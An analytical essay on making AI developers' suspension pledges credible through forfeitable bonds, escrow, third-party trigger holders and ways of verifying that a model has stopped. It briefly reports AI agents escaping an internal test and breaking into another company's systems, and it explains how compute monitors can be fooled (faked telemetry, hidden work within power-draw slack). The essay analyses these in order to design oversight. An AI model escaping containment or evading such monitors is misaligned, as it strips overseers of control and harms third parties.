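# Bonds, escrow and third-party trigger holders for AI suspension pledges

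## What a suspension pledge is and why a promise alone is weak

A suspension pledge is an AI developer's promise to stop running an AI system for a stated time if a stated event occurs. The company making the promise is the pledging developer, the event is the trigger event, and running the system when the pledge requires a halt is a breach. For example, a developer might promise to take a model offline for 90 days if outside testers find that it can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. AI companies have made promises of this general sort since 2023, but a company has strong commercial reasons to break one once the trigger event occurs. Economists and international relations scholars have long studied the same problem in other fields, and developers could borrow their remedies.

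Most published promises take a looser form, the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described it in 2024 in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to install them. A halt is the fallback in this arrangement, whereas a suspension pledge consists entirely of a promise to halt.

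A suspension also differs from a pause in developing new models. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that when one AI developer finds a sufficiently dangerous capability, all of them stop training models, releasing them, giving customers access to similar models already on the market, and publishing related research. A suspension pledge covers the access customers already have and the developer's own use of the system. A company that stops a training run gives up future products, while one that switches off a live model gives up current revenue. A developer can make this pledge only for a model it still controls, because once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a copy can keep running it.

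Unlike a government order to stop, a suspension pledge has terms that the developer sets and can usually rewrite. A regulator or court issues an order, the state punishes disobedience, and the company can contest the order but cannot cancel it. Alaga and Schuett observed that by default nobody can enforce a single developer's pause. They suggested partial remedies, including whistleblower programmes, outside auditors with the right to see documents and interview staff, and legally binding promises that would expose a developer to contractual liability.

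### What changes between the promise and the halt

Suppose a hypothetical developer earns $60 million a day from a model, after running costs, and pledges to halt it for 90 days if a stated event occurs. Keeping the pledge would cost the developer $5.4 billion (90 × $60 million).

When the company makes the promise, that sum is only a possibility. If the managers put the chance of the trigger event at 5%, the expected cost of the pledge is $270 million, and the company benefits immediately: cautious customers sign contracts, worried employees stay, and a legislator considering a stricter rule holds back. If the event happens, the cost becomes $5.4 billion, and the company already has the benefits, which halting the model will not bring a second time. The managers could mean the promise when they make it and still prefer to break it when the event happens. Economists call such a preference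 time-inconsistent.

The company also has to decide each day whether to continue the halt. After 60 days of compliance, restarting for the remaining 30 is still worth $1.8 billion, and by then the engineers may have a repair ready and a rival may be signing up the company's customers. Some reasons for restarting early will be good. For example, the halt may turn out to be a false alarm, meaning a halt or forfeiture that starts although the trigger event or breach did not happen. Outsiders who cannot see the internal evidence will struggle to tell a good reason from an excuse.

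A bare promise has some force, because publicly breaking it loses trust. But the invented developer's managers would have a financial reason to keep it only if they expected that loss of trust to cost more than $5.4 billion, and the loss is uncertain and slow to arrive, and they could partly explain it away. The $5.4 billion is a benchmark, and the true cost of a halt would be lower if customers only postponed their purchases and higher if they left for good.

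### How a promise becomes credible

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up some of its own freedom. One of his examples is a company's legal capacity to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow, because lenders would have no reason to believe its promise to repay. Similarly, a developer that pledges to suspend its AI work gives others little reason to believe the pledge if nobody can enforce it.

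*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rival states about its use of powerful AI, gives the usual definitions. A commitment is a pledge to do or not do something in the future. It is credible if the other side believes that the pledging party will keep it, and in game theory the reason to believe this is that keeping it would be rational when the time comes. The credibility of the invented developer's pledge therefore depends on the choice its managers will face on the day of the trigger event, and hardly at all on their sincerity when they signed it.

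The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to trade in *Credible Commitments* (1983). In his example, a supplier must build specialised equipment to serve one buyer. The equipment is worth little if the buyer later cancels, so a supplier who foresees this will refuse to build it or will charge more. The buyer can reassure the supplier by handing over a hostage, something of value that it loses if it cancels. The hostage deters buyers who expect to cancel from signing, and gives those who do sign a reason not to cancel. Williamson also warned that a holder who would profit from keeping the hostage has a reason to engineer a cancellation, so the best hostage is one that the giver values highly and the holder hardly values at all.

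In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between sinking costs, which a state pays whether or not it keeps its word, and tying hands, which means arranging costs that it pays only if it reneges. The invented developer can do either. Suppose it spends $500 million on a safety laboratory before it announces its pledge. When the trigger event comes, that money is gone whether or not the company halts, so it doesn't change the incentive to halt. Outsiders may still learn something from the spending, since a firm indifferent to safety would be less likely to do it. If the company instead deposits $500 million that it will lose on breach, halting becomes $500 million more attractive, though that is far short of $5.4 billion.

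In Fearon's model, leaders who tie their hands do better on average than leaders who sink costs, but they run a greater risk of war because they would lose so much by backing down. A developer that ties its hands may likewise have to continue a halt that everyone involved now thinks is pointless.

Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties for states that also apply to companies. First, the pledging party may grow much stronger before its promise is tested, so a cost that looked heavy at signing looks light later. If the hypothetical developer's earnings double before the trigger event, a 90-day halt costs $10.8 billion, and a penalty fixed in dollars is half as large relative to earnings. Second, the party's character may change as new managers and investors inherit a promise they never made. Partly for such reasons, Patell and Guest look beyond costs to what they call foreclosure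 guarantees, which are steps that would make it difficult or impossible for a state to do what it has promised not to do.

### Bonds, trigger holders and automatic triggers

A forfeitable bond makes it more expensive for a developer to break its pledge. The developer puts up money or collateral in advance and loses it if it runs the system when it has promised not to. (A bond here is not a tradeable loan.) The developer can hardly hold its own bond, so the arrangement needs escrow, in which a third party holds money, keys or authority and releases them only on agreed conditions. The developer can still break the pledge and lose the bond, and a rich enough company may come to treat the loss as a fee.

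A trigger holder is a third party with the power to halt the system or to declare that the developer must halt it. The power can be technical. For example, the trigger holder may keep a cryptographic key that the model needs to run. The $5.4 billion still tempts the managers, but they cannot run the model without the trigger holder. This arrangement can fail if the trigger holder hesitates, gives in to pressure or halts the model without cause, or if the developer has kept a spare copy that runs without the key.

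An automatic trigger is a contract term that takes effect when a measured indicator crosses a set line, so nobody has to make a decision or need the courage to act. For example, a cloud company might agree with the developer to cut off computing power on the day a named laboratory publishes a test score above a set figure. But an indicator can cross its line for innocent reasons and set off a false alarm, and a developer with influence over the indicator can keep it from crossing.

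Developers can combine these devices, for instance by letting an automatic trigger release the bond. The parties can often change or cancel any such arrangement later. They may do so in honest response to new facts, or to escape the pledge shortly before it would require a suspension.

### The record of unsecured promises

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks with risk thresholds they chose themselves and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Three developers already had such frameworks, and Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment shows that their terms for halting differed. OpenAI said it would deploy only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. Google DeepMind said it would put deployment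 or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", so it could keep its promise without halting anything.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored how well the 16 signatories had kept the commitments that the White House secured in 2023. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

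A zero here means that the researchers did not find sufficient public documentation. Only one commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish any, so some may have done more than they showed. None of the eight commitments obliged a company to switch off a product. They covered matters such as safety testing, information sharing, watermarks and research, all of which should cost far less than a 90-day halt. If companies show no follow-up on cheap promises, outsiders have little reason to rely on an expensive one. Wang and colleagues partly blame the design of the commitments, which were often vaguely worded and came with no system for monitoring what the companies did. Voluntary measures also carry no penalties.

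The best-known promise to halt came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In September 2023 it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote in the original text, which PC Gamer quoted in 2026, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

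Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained something close to a suspension pledge. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, which guard against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers, and Anthropic could neither install them nor find adequate interim measures, it would replace the model with a less capable one. It would also pause the training of comparable models until it met the security standard. This was weaker than a full suspension pledge. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, judged whether the safeguards sufficed. The halt had no stated length, and the substitute model would presumably have kept earning money.

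Version 2.2 also left two ways out. First, a footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, note that the 2023 version of this exception covered only an "extreme emergency". Second, the board could, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, approve changes to the policy proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

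Anthropic amended its policy to drop the commitment to pause, in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong claim that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies did not settle the matter, because more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Anthropic also said that government action on safety had been slow, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher-level safeguards alone.

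In its later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, added a reason that applies to any pledge with a costly trigger. As Williams and Freund summarise it, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to make the finding. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he said he had felt the pressure. A forfeitable bond would strengthen this incentive unless someone other than the developer decided whether the trigger event had happened. Karnofsky also argued that a rigid promise can hold a company to actions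 that do little for safety if its makers predicted the future badly. That objection is stronger against a secured pledge than a bare one.

Outside opinion on the change was divided. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but came to see the change more favourably, because they thought candour about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. But they argued that a real pause would have been a credible signal of serious risk, and they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

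Critics overstate how strongly the episode shows a breach; it is better evidence of renegotiation. Anthropic had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025, and it said it was rewriting the policy before it reached the higher levels. By its own account, then, the condition for a halt had not arisen. Anthropic removed the pledge while that was still easy to do, under rules it had published. Version 3.4 of the policy still commits the company to delay development and deployment in some cases, chiefly when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. That commitment lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

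Developers sometimes withdraw a system, feature or update without having pledged to. In March 2016 Microsoft took down Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot, within a day of its launch, after users provoked it into racist posts. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people because it had produced historically inaccurate pictures. Google began to restore the feature about six months later, using a newer image model, Imagen 3. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering, and restored an earlier version.

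These halts are evidence that developers will sometimes interrupt their own work. But they were easier to make than the hypothetical developer's 90-day suspension, because Tay was an experiment, Google switched off a single feature, and OpenAI's customers still had a model to use. Each company also chose when to halt and how much to halt. If it had decided to carry on, outsiders would have had no promise to hold it to.

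None of the promises described here required a developer to put up money that it would lose on breach, or gave an outsider the power to halt a model. Anthropic came nearest to sharing authority in April 2026, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request external review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers, but this did not let the trust halt a model. A developer could have agreed to a bond or an off switch in a private contract with a customer, insurer or investor, and the published policies would not necessarily show it.

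## Wording the pledge so that a breach can be proved

Before anyone can claim a developer's bond, someone must establish that the trigger event happened and that the developer kept the model running afterwards. A trigger holder must also know whether the event happened, so that it doesn't switch the model off without cause, and whether the model is still running, so that it can tell if the switch worked. An automatic trigger replaces judgement about the event with a measurement, but someone must still check that the model stopped.

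The two facts call for different evidence and usually different judges. Biologists and model testers can judge whether a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, but they have to run the model to find out. Engineers can check whether the model is off by inspecting servers and records.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of powers to halt machines, describes a US government order of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The two sides disagreed only about the reason for stopping, so proof that the models were offline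 would not have settled the dispute.

Drafters have little existing wording to copy. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None of them fully explains how to coordinate a halt or when operation may resume.

### California's definition of a full shutdown

One of the most detailed definitions of a shutdown is in SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to switch them off. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model controlled by a developer, and all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.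 A covered model was, roughly, one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million.

The bill required a developer to have the capability for a full shutdown before it began training, but did not require it to use that capability in any particular case. The developer only had to describe, in a safety protocol it wrote itself, the conditions in which it would. A suspension pledge has to add the duty to shut down, and the bill's definition of a full shutdown is a useful test of what else the pledge needs.

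### Which copies and which uses

A model is a file of weights, and a developer usually holds many copies of it. A pledge can identify the file by its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents. But the fingerprint changes if even one weight changes, so the pledge also needs wording that covers altered versions.

SB 1047 treated copies and modified versions of a model as "derivatives", but its definition has a gap. It covers exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning (further training on new data). Read literally, it covers fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which was probably a drafting slip. A developer that spent $2 million fine-tuning a halted model could argue that the result was neither a covered model nor a derivative, and keep selling it.

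The words "controlled by a developer" leave out copies in other hands. A cloud company may serve the model from its own machines under licence, and a government agency may keep a private copy. If the developer has no right to recall such copies, it cannot honestly promise that they will stop. So the pledge should list the partners who hold weights, and their contracts should oblige them to halt as well. SB 1047 also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that a customer was using to run models, which would have provided a second switch outside the developer's hands. (Renamed and successor models raise a separate problem of evasion.)

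The next choice is which activities must stop. Withdrawing public access is the most visible step, but the developer's own staff may keep using the model to write code or do research. SB 1047 did not define "operation", and nothing in the definition exempts internal use. The June order went further by expressly covering Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Read literally, a full shutdown would also end the safety testing a developer needs to find the fault and show that a repair works. Before restoring general access, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the bypass, and it presumably ran the model to check the result. A workable pledge therefore has to allow some testing, but this exception is the easiest to abuse because a developer can describe almost any internal use as a test.

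AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are even harder to halt cleanly. As Perez explains, the model only produces a request, such as an instruction to send an email, and a separate program carries it out. Cutting off the model prevents new requests, but the program may still work through those in its queue or pass the job to another model. An abrupt cut can also do damage, for example by leaving a payment half made. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems "to a halt in a safe state" but leaves open what counts as safe. A pledge should specify which closing steps an agent may take and by when.

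### How far, how soon and for how long

A breach is easiest to prove if the pledge requires a full stop, because any output after the deadline is a violation. A partial stop would harm customers less. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and a pledge might let hospitals and power companies keep using the model. But then an inspector who found the model running would also have to establish who was using it. Offering customers a weaker substitute model avoids this problem, but it keeps the developer's chips busy, which makes it harder to confirm that the stronger model is off.

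SB 1047 set no deadline beyond "promptly". The invented developer earns $2.5 million an hour, so it would profit from a loose reading of that word. The June case suggests that hours are enough to end public access. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Partners' copies and working agents may need longer. The deadline should run from when the developer receives notice, because the trigger event may happen before anyone knows of it.

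SB 1047 also set no length for the shutdown and no conditions for ending it. A pledge of 90 days settles the length only if it says when the 90 days start. If they start at the trigger event and the invented developer halts ten days late, it can still restart on the original date, having earned an extra $600 million. If they start when an inspector signs off the halt, the developer loses $60 million for each day the inspector is slow. A fairer rule counts from the time the halt was complete, according to the evidence.

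### Evidence that a model has stopped

Under a pledge, a model is halted when no chip is using its weights to produce output for anyone, apart from stated exceptions. Keeping the weights is not a breach, since the developer will need them again after 90 days. One recorded answer can prove that a model is running, but an inspector can show that it is not running only by accounting for every chip that could hold a copy.

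Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that declared uses of chips are what the operator claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A developer that halts one model while running others has to satisfy an inspector on both. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted from prohibited computations.

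| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | State in 2026 | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs and billing records | Whether customers still receive answers | Unbilled use, and records the developer has altered | In everyday commercial use | Minutes for public access, otherwise the next audit |
| Host telemetry | Which chips are busy, and roughly on what kind of work | Which model is running, and false readings | Hosts already collect it; nobody has a tamper-resistant version | Seconds to minutes if the readings are honest |
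| Power draw | That chips are idle or doing unfamiliar work | Which model is running among others | Tested on single chips and in simulation | Seconds at one chip, up to a day for a site |
| Network monitoring | Answers leaving a site | Work that stays inside it | Designed but not built | Whenever an auditor checks the stored records |
| Signed reports from chips | What software and weights a chip loaded | Chips that do not report | Some security features on sale; full checks need research | Minutes, if it works |

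An outsider can test public access by sending the model a request. Customers' invoices provide a check on the developer's own books. Cloud hosts already log chip-hours, chip types, power and network bandwidth for commercial reasons (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). If the invented developer claimed to have halted its main product but its chip-hours did not fall, it would have to explain why. If it owned its data centres, however, no independent host would hold such records.

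Telemetry, the readings that chips give about their own activity, can separate broad types of work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters available on any Nvidia GPU to tell training from inference (running a finished model to produce answers). Their classifier was about 98% accurate, but detection fell to 43% against one disguised form of training. A suspension pledge depends instead on which model is answering. They cite separate work that told families of inference workloads apart with 87 to 93% accuracy, but the measurement added an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300%, which would be unworkable in a live service. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, add that software under the operator's control reads these counters, so the operator could invent the readings or replay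 old ones.

A power meter outside the operator's control avoids that weakness. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

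The detector could also fail silently. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden run and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. An inspector would therefore have to watch the recording of the permitted work, then test the monitor by running something forbidden. An alarm means only that the chip did undeclared work, so it would lead to an investigation and could not by itself justify taking a bond. Kimpson's permitted work came from one small model, and he did not test whether the detector could notice a second model answering questions, which is the case that matters most for a suspension pledge.

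Energy also sets a limit on how much computation a developer could hide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate β, the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the same period. Leaving aside overheads such as cooling, the energy limit is:

β = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one declared operation might take, and r_hidden is the least energy that one hidden operation could take. Suppose declared work fills half the machine at a cost of between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, and hidden work costs 1.0. Then β is 0.5 × 0.4 / 1.0, or 0.2. The operator runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, lets the inspector assume that it was expensive,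 and spends the difference on hidden work. (The hidden work must also fit into the machine time left over.)

On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case β was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. One deliberately evasive schedule reached at least 0.41. Under the strictest extra conditions, including the power to rerun the declared work, the worst-case β fell to 0.059. The more legitimate work a developer runs, the more hidden work it can disguise. In the formula, β falls to zero when declared work stops, leaving only the slack in overheads. A halt is therefore much easier to verify if the developer empties whole machines rather than spreading other models across them.

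Whole-site meters are cheaper to install, but they are suited to detecting training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular pulse that large training runs produce about once a second. In simulated data, their method caught at least 87% of the best-hidden runs within a day. It treats inference as normal background activity, so it could help to confirm that training had stopped, but not that a finished model had stopped running.

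Turning the power off is the surest method. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest unplugging a data centre, or particular chips in it, and confirming the shutdown with power readings, thermal imaging, cameras or inspections. Because this also stops everything else running on those chips, *The Closing Window* (2026) treats it as a last resort between states. A developer could avoid that problem by keeping the pledged model on separate machines.

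Network monitoring would check for the model's answers leaving the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that records a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later pick records at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks would find one about 96% of the time. The team estimates that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would detect results leaving the site but not the computation itself, and someone would have to guard the building against other connections.

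Signed reports from chips (attestation) could give the most direct evidence of a breach. A chip would use a built-in secret key to sign a statement of what it had loaded, and an inspector could check the weights against the fingerprint in the pledge. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but that developers could probably get round them until research makes substantial progress. Some existing chips may need replacing. Each report covers only the chip that sends it, so the inspector also needs a reliable inventory of chips.

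### The developer's own use

When a developer keeps a halted model running for its own staff, no customer notices and no invoice records it. This use can also take little computing. Baker and colleagues studied rules for activity on thousands of chips over several months, whereas a research team might need a handful of servers. Even the best figure for power metering, 0.059, would leave nearly 6% of a machine's capacity unaccounted for. If the same were true across the invented developer's whole fleet, its engineers could probably do a good deal of work with that capacity.

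An incident at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to detect what happens inside an AI company. Perez recounts that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders would have had no intrusion to detect.

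Network records help where staff send requests to a data centre from outside, because those requests cross the monitored line, but not with agents that work entirely inside the data centre. For now, evidence about internal use has to come largely from people. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as simple methods with precedents but uncertain effect, because they depend on how many people know and how loyal those people are. Many engineers would notice if a whole company kept using a halted model, but five people with a private copy might keep it secret.

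A pledge can reduce the problem in advance by requiring the developer to keep the weights only at listed sites, log every use of them by staff, and move them to sealed storage during a halt. It can also let an inspector draw conclusions from missing records. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation.

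### A sample clause

In the invented developer's pledge, the Tester judges whether the trigger event has happened, and the Monitor judges whether the model has stopped. The pledge might read as follows, with the words lawyers would probably dispute in bold.

> 1. If the Tester reports in writing that the Model **can guide an untrained person** through making a biological weapon, the Developer will halt the Model within 24 hours of receiving the report and keep it halted for 90 consecutive days.
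> 2. "The Model" means the weights whose fingerprint appears in the Schedule, every copy of them, and every model that anyone has made by **altering** them. It includes copies that partners hold under licence.
> 3. The Model is halted when no chip uses it to produce output for anyone, including the Developer's staff and automated agents. **Safety testing** that the Monitor approved in advance is exempt.
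> 4. During the 24 hours, agents already at work may take only the steps they need to reach **a safe state**.
> 5. The Monitor determines when the halt was **complete**, and the 90 days begin at that time. If the Developer does not supply records within 48 hours after the Monitor **reasonably** requests them, the Monitor may treat the Model as running.

| Disputed words | How the developer might read them | A tighter version |
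|---|---|---|
| can guide an untrained person | The volunteers needed some help, or had taken a biology course | Name the test, the volunteers' background and the pass mark |
| altering | A new model trained on the old one's answers does not contain its weights | Say whether models trained on its output count |
| safety testing | Engineers test the model by using it for their daily work | Cap the number of requests and let the Monitor see them all |
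| a safe state | An agent needs two more weeks to finish its project safely | List the allowed steps, such as cancelling orders and saving files |
| complete | The halt was complete when public access ended, although partners were still running copies | Require written confirmation from every partner on a list |
| reasonably | The request would reveal trade secrets | List the records in advance, and say who may read them |

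Tighter wording also has drawbacks. A named test may measure the wrong thing, and a fixed list of closing steps may omit one that an agent needs. Under the rule on missing records, a developer whose logging system failed for 48 hours could lose its bond even if the model was switched off the whole time. The developer could reduce that risk by sending copies of its logs to the Monitor every day, starting well before any trigger event.

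## How large a forfeitable bond has to be

A forfeitable bond deters a breach if the developer expects to lose at least as much by running the model as it gains. Let g be the developer's gain from one day of breach and f the sum it forfeits for that day. Let q be the probability that an inspector proves the breach and the developer then actually loses the money. The expected loss is q × f, so the bond deters when:

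q × f ≥ g, which means f ≥ g / q

The hypothetical developer earns $60 million a day from its model. Suppose the Monitor, who judges whether the model has stopped, can prove a breach on 80% of days, and the holder of the bond pays out in 75% of proven cases. Then q is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, and the forfeit has to be $100 million a day. A 90-day pledge therefore needs a $9 billion bond. The developer would earn only $5.4 billion by ignoring the pledge, but the bond has to be larger because the developer expects to escape the forfeit on 40% of the days.

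If q were 0.3, the forfeit would double to $200 million a day and the bond to $18 billion. If q were 0.9, a bond of $6 billion would be enough. A developer that wants to deposit less money therefore has a reason to let inspectors see more. A penalty of $20 million a day, the figure in the AI Kill Switch Act, would recover only a third of the hypothetical developer's gain even if the developer had to pay every time.

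### What counts as the gain

The gain from running the model instead of halting it can be larger than a day's profit, because some customers who leave during a halt will never return. If the developer expects to lose $1.8 billion from them, g rises by $20 million for each of the 90 days, to $80 million. With q at 0.6, the forfeit rises to $133 million a day and the bond to $12 billion.

The prospect of losing trust also deters a breach, so it reduces the bond needed. If the managers think a proven breach would cost them $2 billion in future business, the $9 billion bond can shrink to $7 billion. Outsiders should be cautious about accepting this reduction, because the developer supplies the estimate.

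Anthropic's accounts give a rough check on the $60 million. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026), a Fortune analysis of the company's share prospectus, reports revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The difference is about $66 million a day across all of Anthropic's models, before salaries and other expenses.

But a halt may not save the computing costs. The prospectus lists $630 billion of computing contracts, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of them by value. Such a developer pays for its chips whether or not it uses them. If it had no other use for them, each day of a halt would cost it the full revenue, about $127 million on Anthropic's figures, and a bond would have to reach $19 billion at q = 0.6. In practice the developer would move some chips to other models, so the true gain lies between the two figures.

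### Different breaches, different odds

The value of q depends on how the developer chooses to break its pledge. Internal use is much harder to prove than a reopened public service. The table gives invented figures for three kinds of breach, again assuming that the holder pays out in 75% of proven cases.

| Breach | Gain per day | Chance of proof | q | Forfeit needed per day | Bond for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
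| Reopening the service to everyone | $60 million | 100% | 0.75 | $80 million | $7.2 billion |
| Serving a few customers privately | $15 million | 40% | 0.3 | $50 million | $4.5 billion |
| Letting its own researchers use the model | $12 million | 10% | 0.075 | $160 million | $14.4 billion |

On these figures, a $9 billion bond would keep the public service closed, but the developer would still profit from using the model in secret. Secret internal use is worth a fifth as much as the public service but needs a bond twice as large, because the chance of proving it is only 10%. Raising that chance to 20% would cut the required bond to $7.2 billion. Logs of staff use and protection for whistleblowers would probably cost less than a bigger bond.

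Inspectors also make mistakes in the other direction. Suppose there is a probability a that a developer which has halted its model loses the day's forfeit anyway. Halting then has an expected cost too, and the condition becomes:

(q − a) × f ≥ g

If a is 0.05 and q is 0.6, the forfeit has to be $109 million a day, which makes the bond $9.8 billion over 90 days. An honest developer would expect to lose about $490 million of it to false alarms. The rule that lets the Monitor treat the model as running when records are missing raises both q and a, so it helps only if it catches more real breaches than logging failures.

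### Why the forfeit should accrue daily

Suppose the developer would forfeit the whole $9 billion bond on the first proven breach. Until then the threat would be very strong. On the last day of the halt, the managers would be risking $9 billion to earn $60 million. But if the Monitor proved a breach on day one, the developer could still earn $5.3 billion by breaching for the remaining 89 days, and would have no financial reason left to halt.

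An accident could have the same result. Say a partner company forgets to switch off one copy of the model, and the Monitor finds it on the second day. Under a single forfeit, the developer loses everything for a minor lapse, and the bond has no effect for the rest of the period. The holder might foresee this and hesitate to declare a breach, which would lower q.

A daily forfeit gives the developer a reason to stop even after it has broken the pledge. If it runs the model for 30 days and the Monitor proves a violation on each day, it loses $3 billion. The other $6 billion still covers the remaining 60 days at $100 million each, so stopping on day 31 saves the developer as much per day as stopping on day one.

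The sample pledge complicates this arithmetic because it requires 90 consecutive days. A developer that halted for 40 days, ran the model for ten and then stopped again would owe a fresh 90 days, but only $8 billion would remain, enough for 80. The contract could require the developer to refill the account, but the developer could break that promise too. Collecting a reserve at the start is safer. A $3 billion reserve, for instance, would cover 30 days of proven breach before the remaining deposit became too small to cover a full 90-day halt.

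Some gains from a breach also come all at once. In a single day, a company's researchers might have the model answer thousands of saved-up questions, then work from the answers for months. A larger forfeit for the first proven day would deter this, but it would bring back some of the harshness towards accidental breaches. The contract could reserve the larger sum for breaches the developer concealed.

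### What it costs to tie up the money

The developer gets the bond back if it keeps its pledge, so the deposit costs it only the extra return the money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose the developer could make 12% a year by investing in its own business, while the escrow account earns 4% on government debt. A $9 billion bond then costs 8% of that sum, or $720 million a year, and a $12 billion bond costs $960 million a year.

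Securing the promise would therefore cost $720 million a year, more than twice the $270 million a year that the promise itself is expected to cost at a 5% chance of the trigger event. The managers can also be confident of the $720 million, whereas they may privately believe the trigger event will never happen.

For the richest developers, the obstacle is the bond's cost more than their ability to pay it. Tully reports that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a $9 billion bond would take about 7% of it. But Anthropic also has large commitments, and it had generated only about $3.45 billion of free cash in the first half of the year. A developer with $5 billion in the bank could not post the bond.

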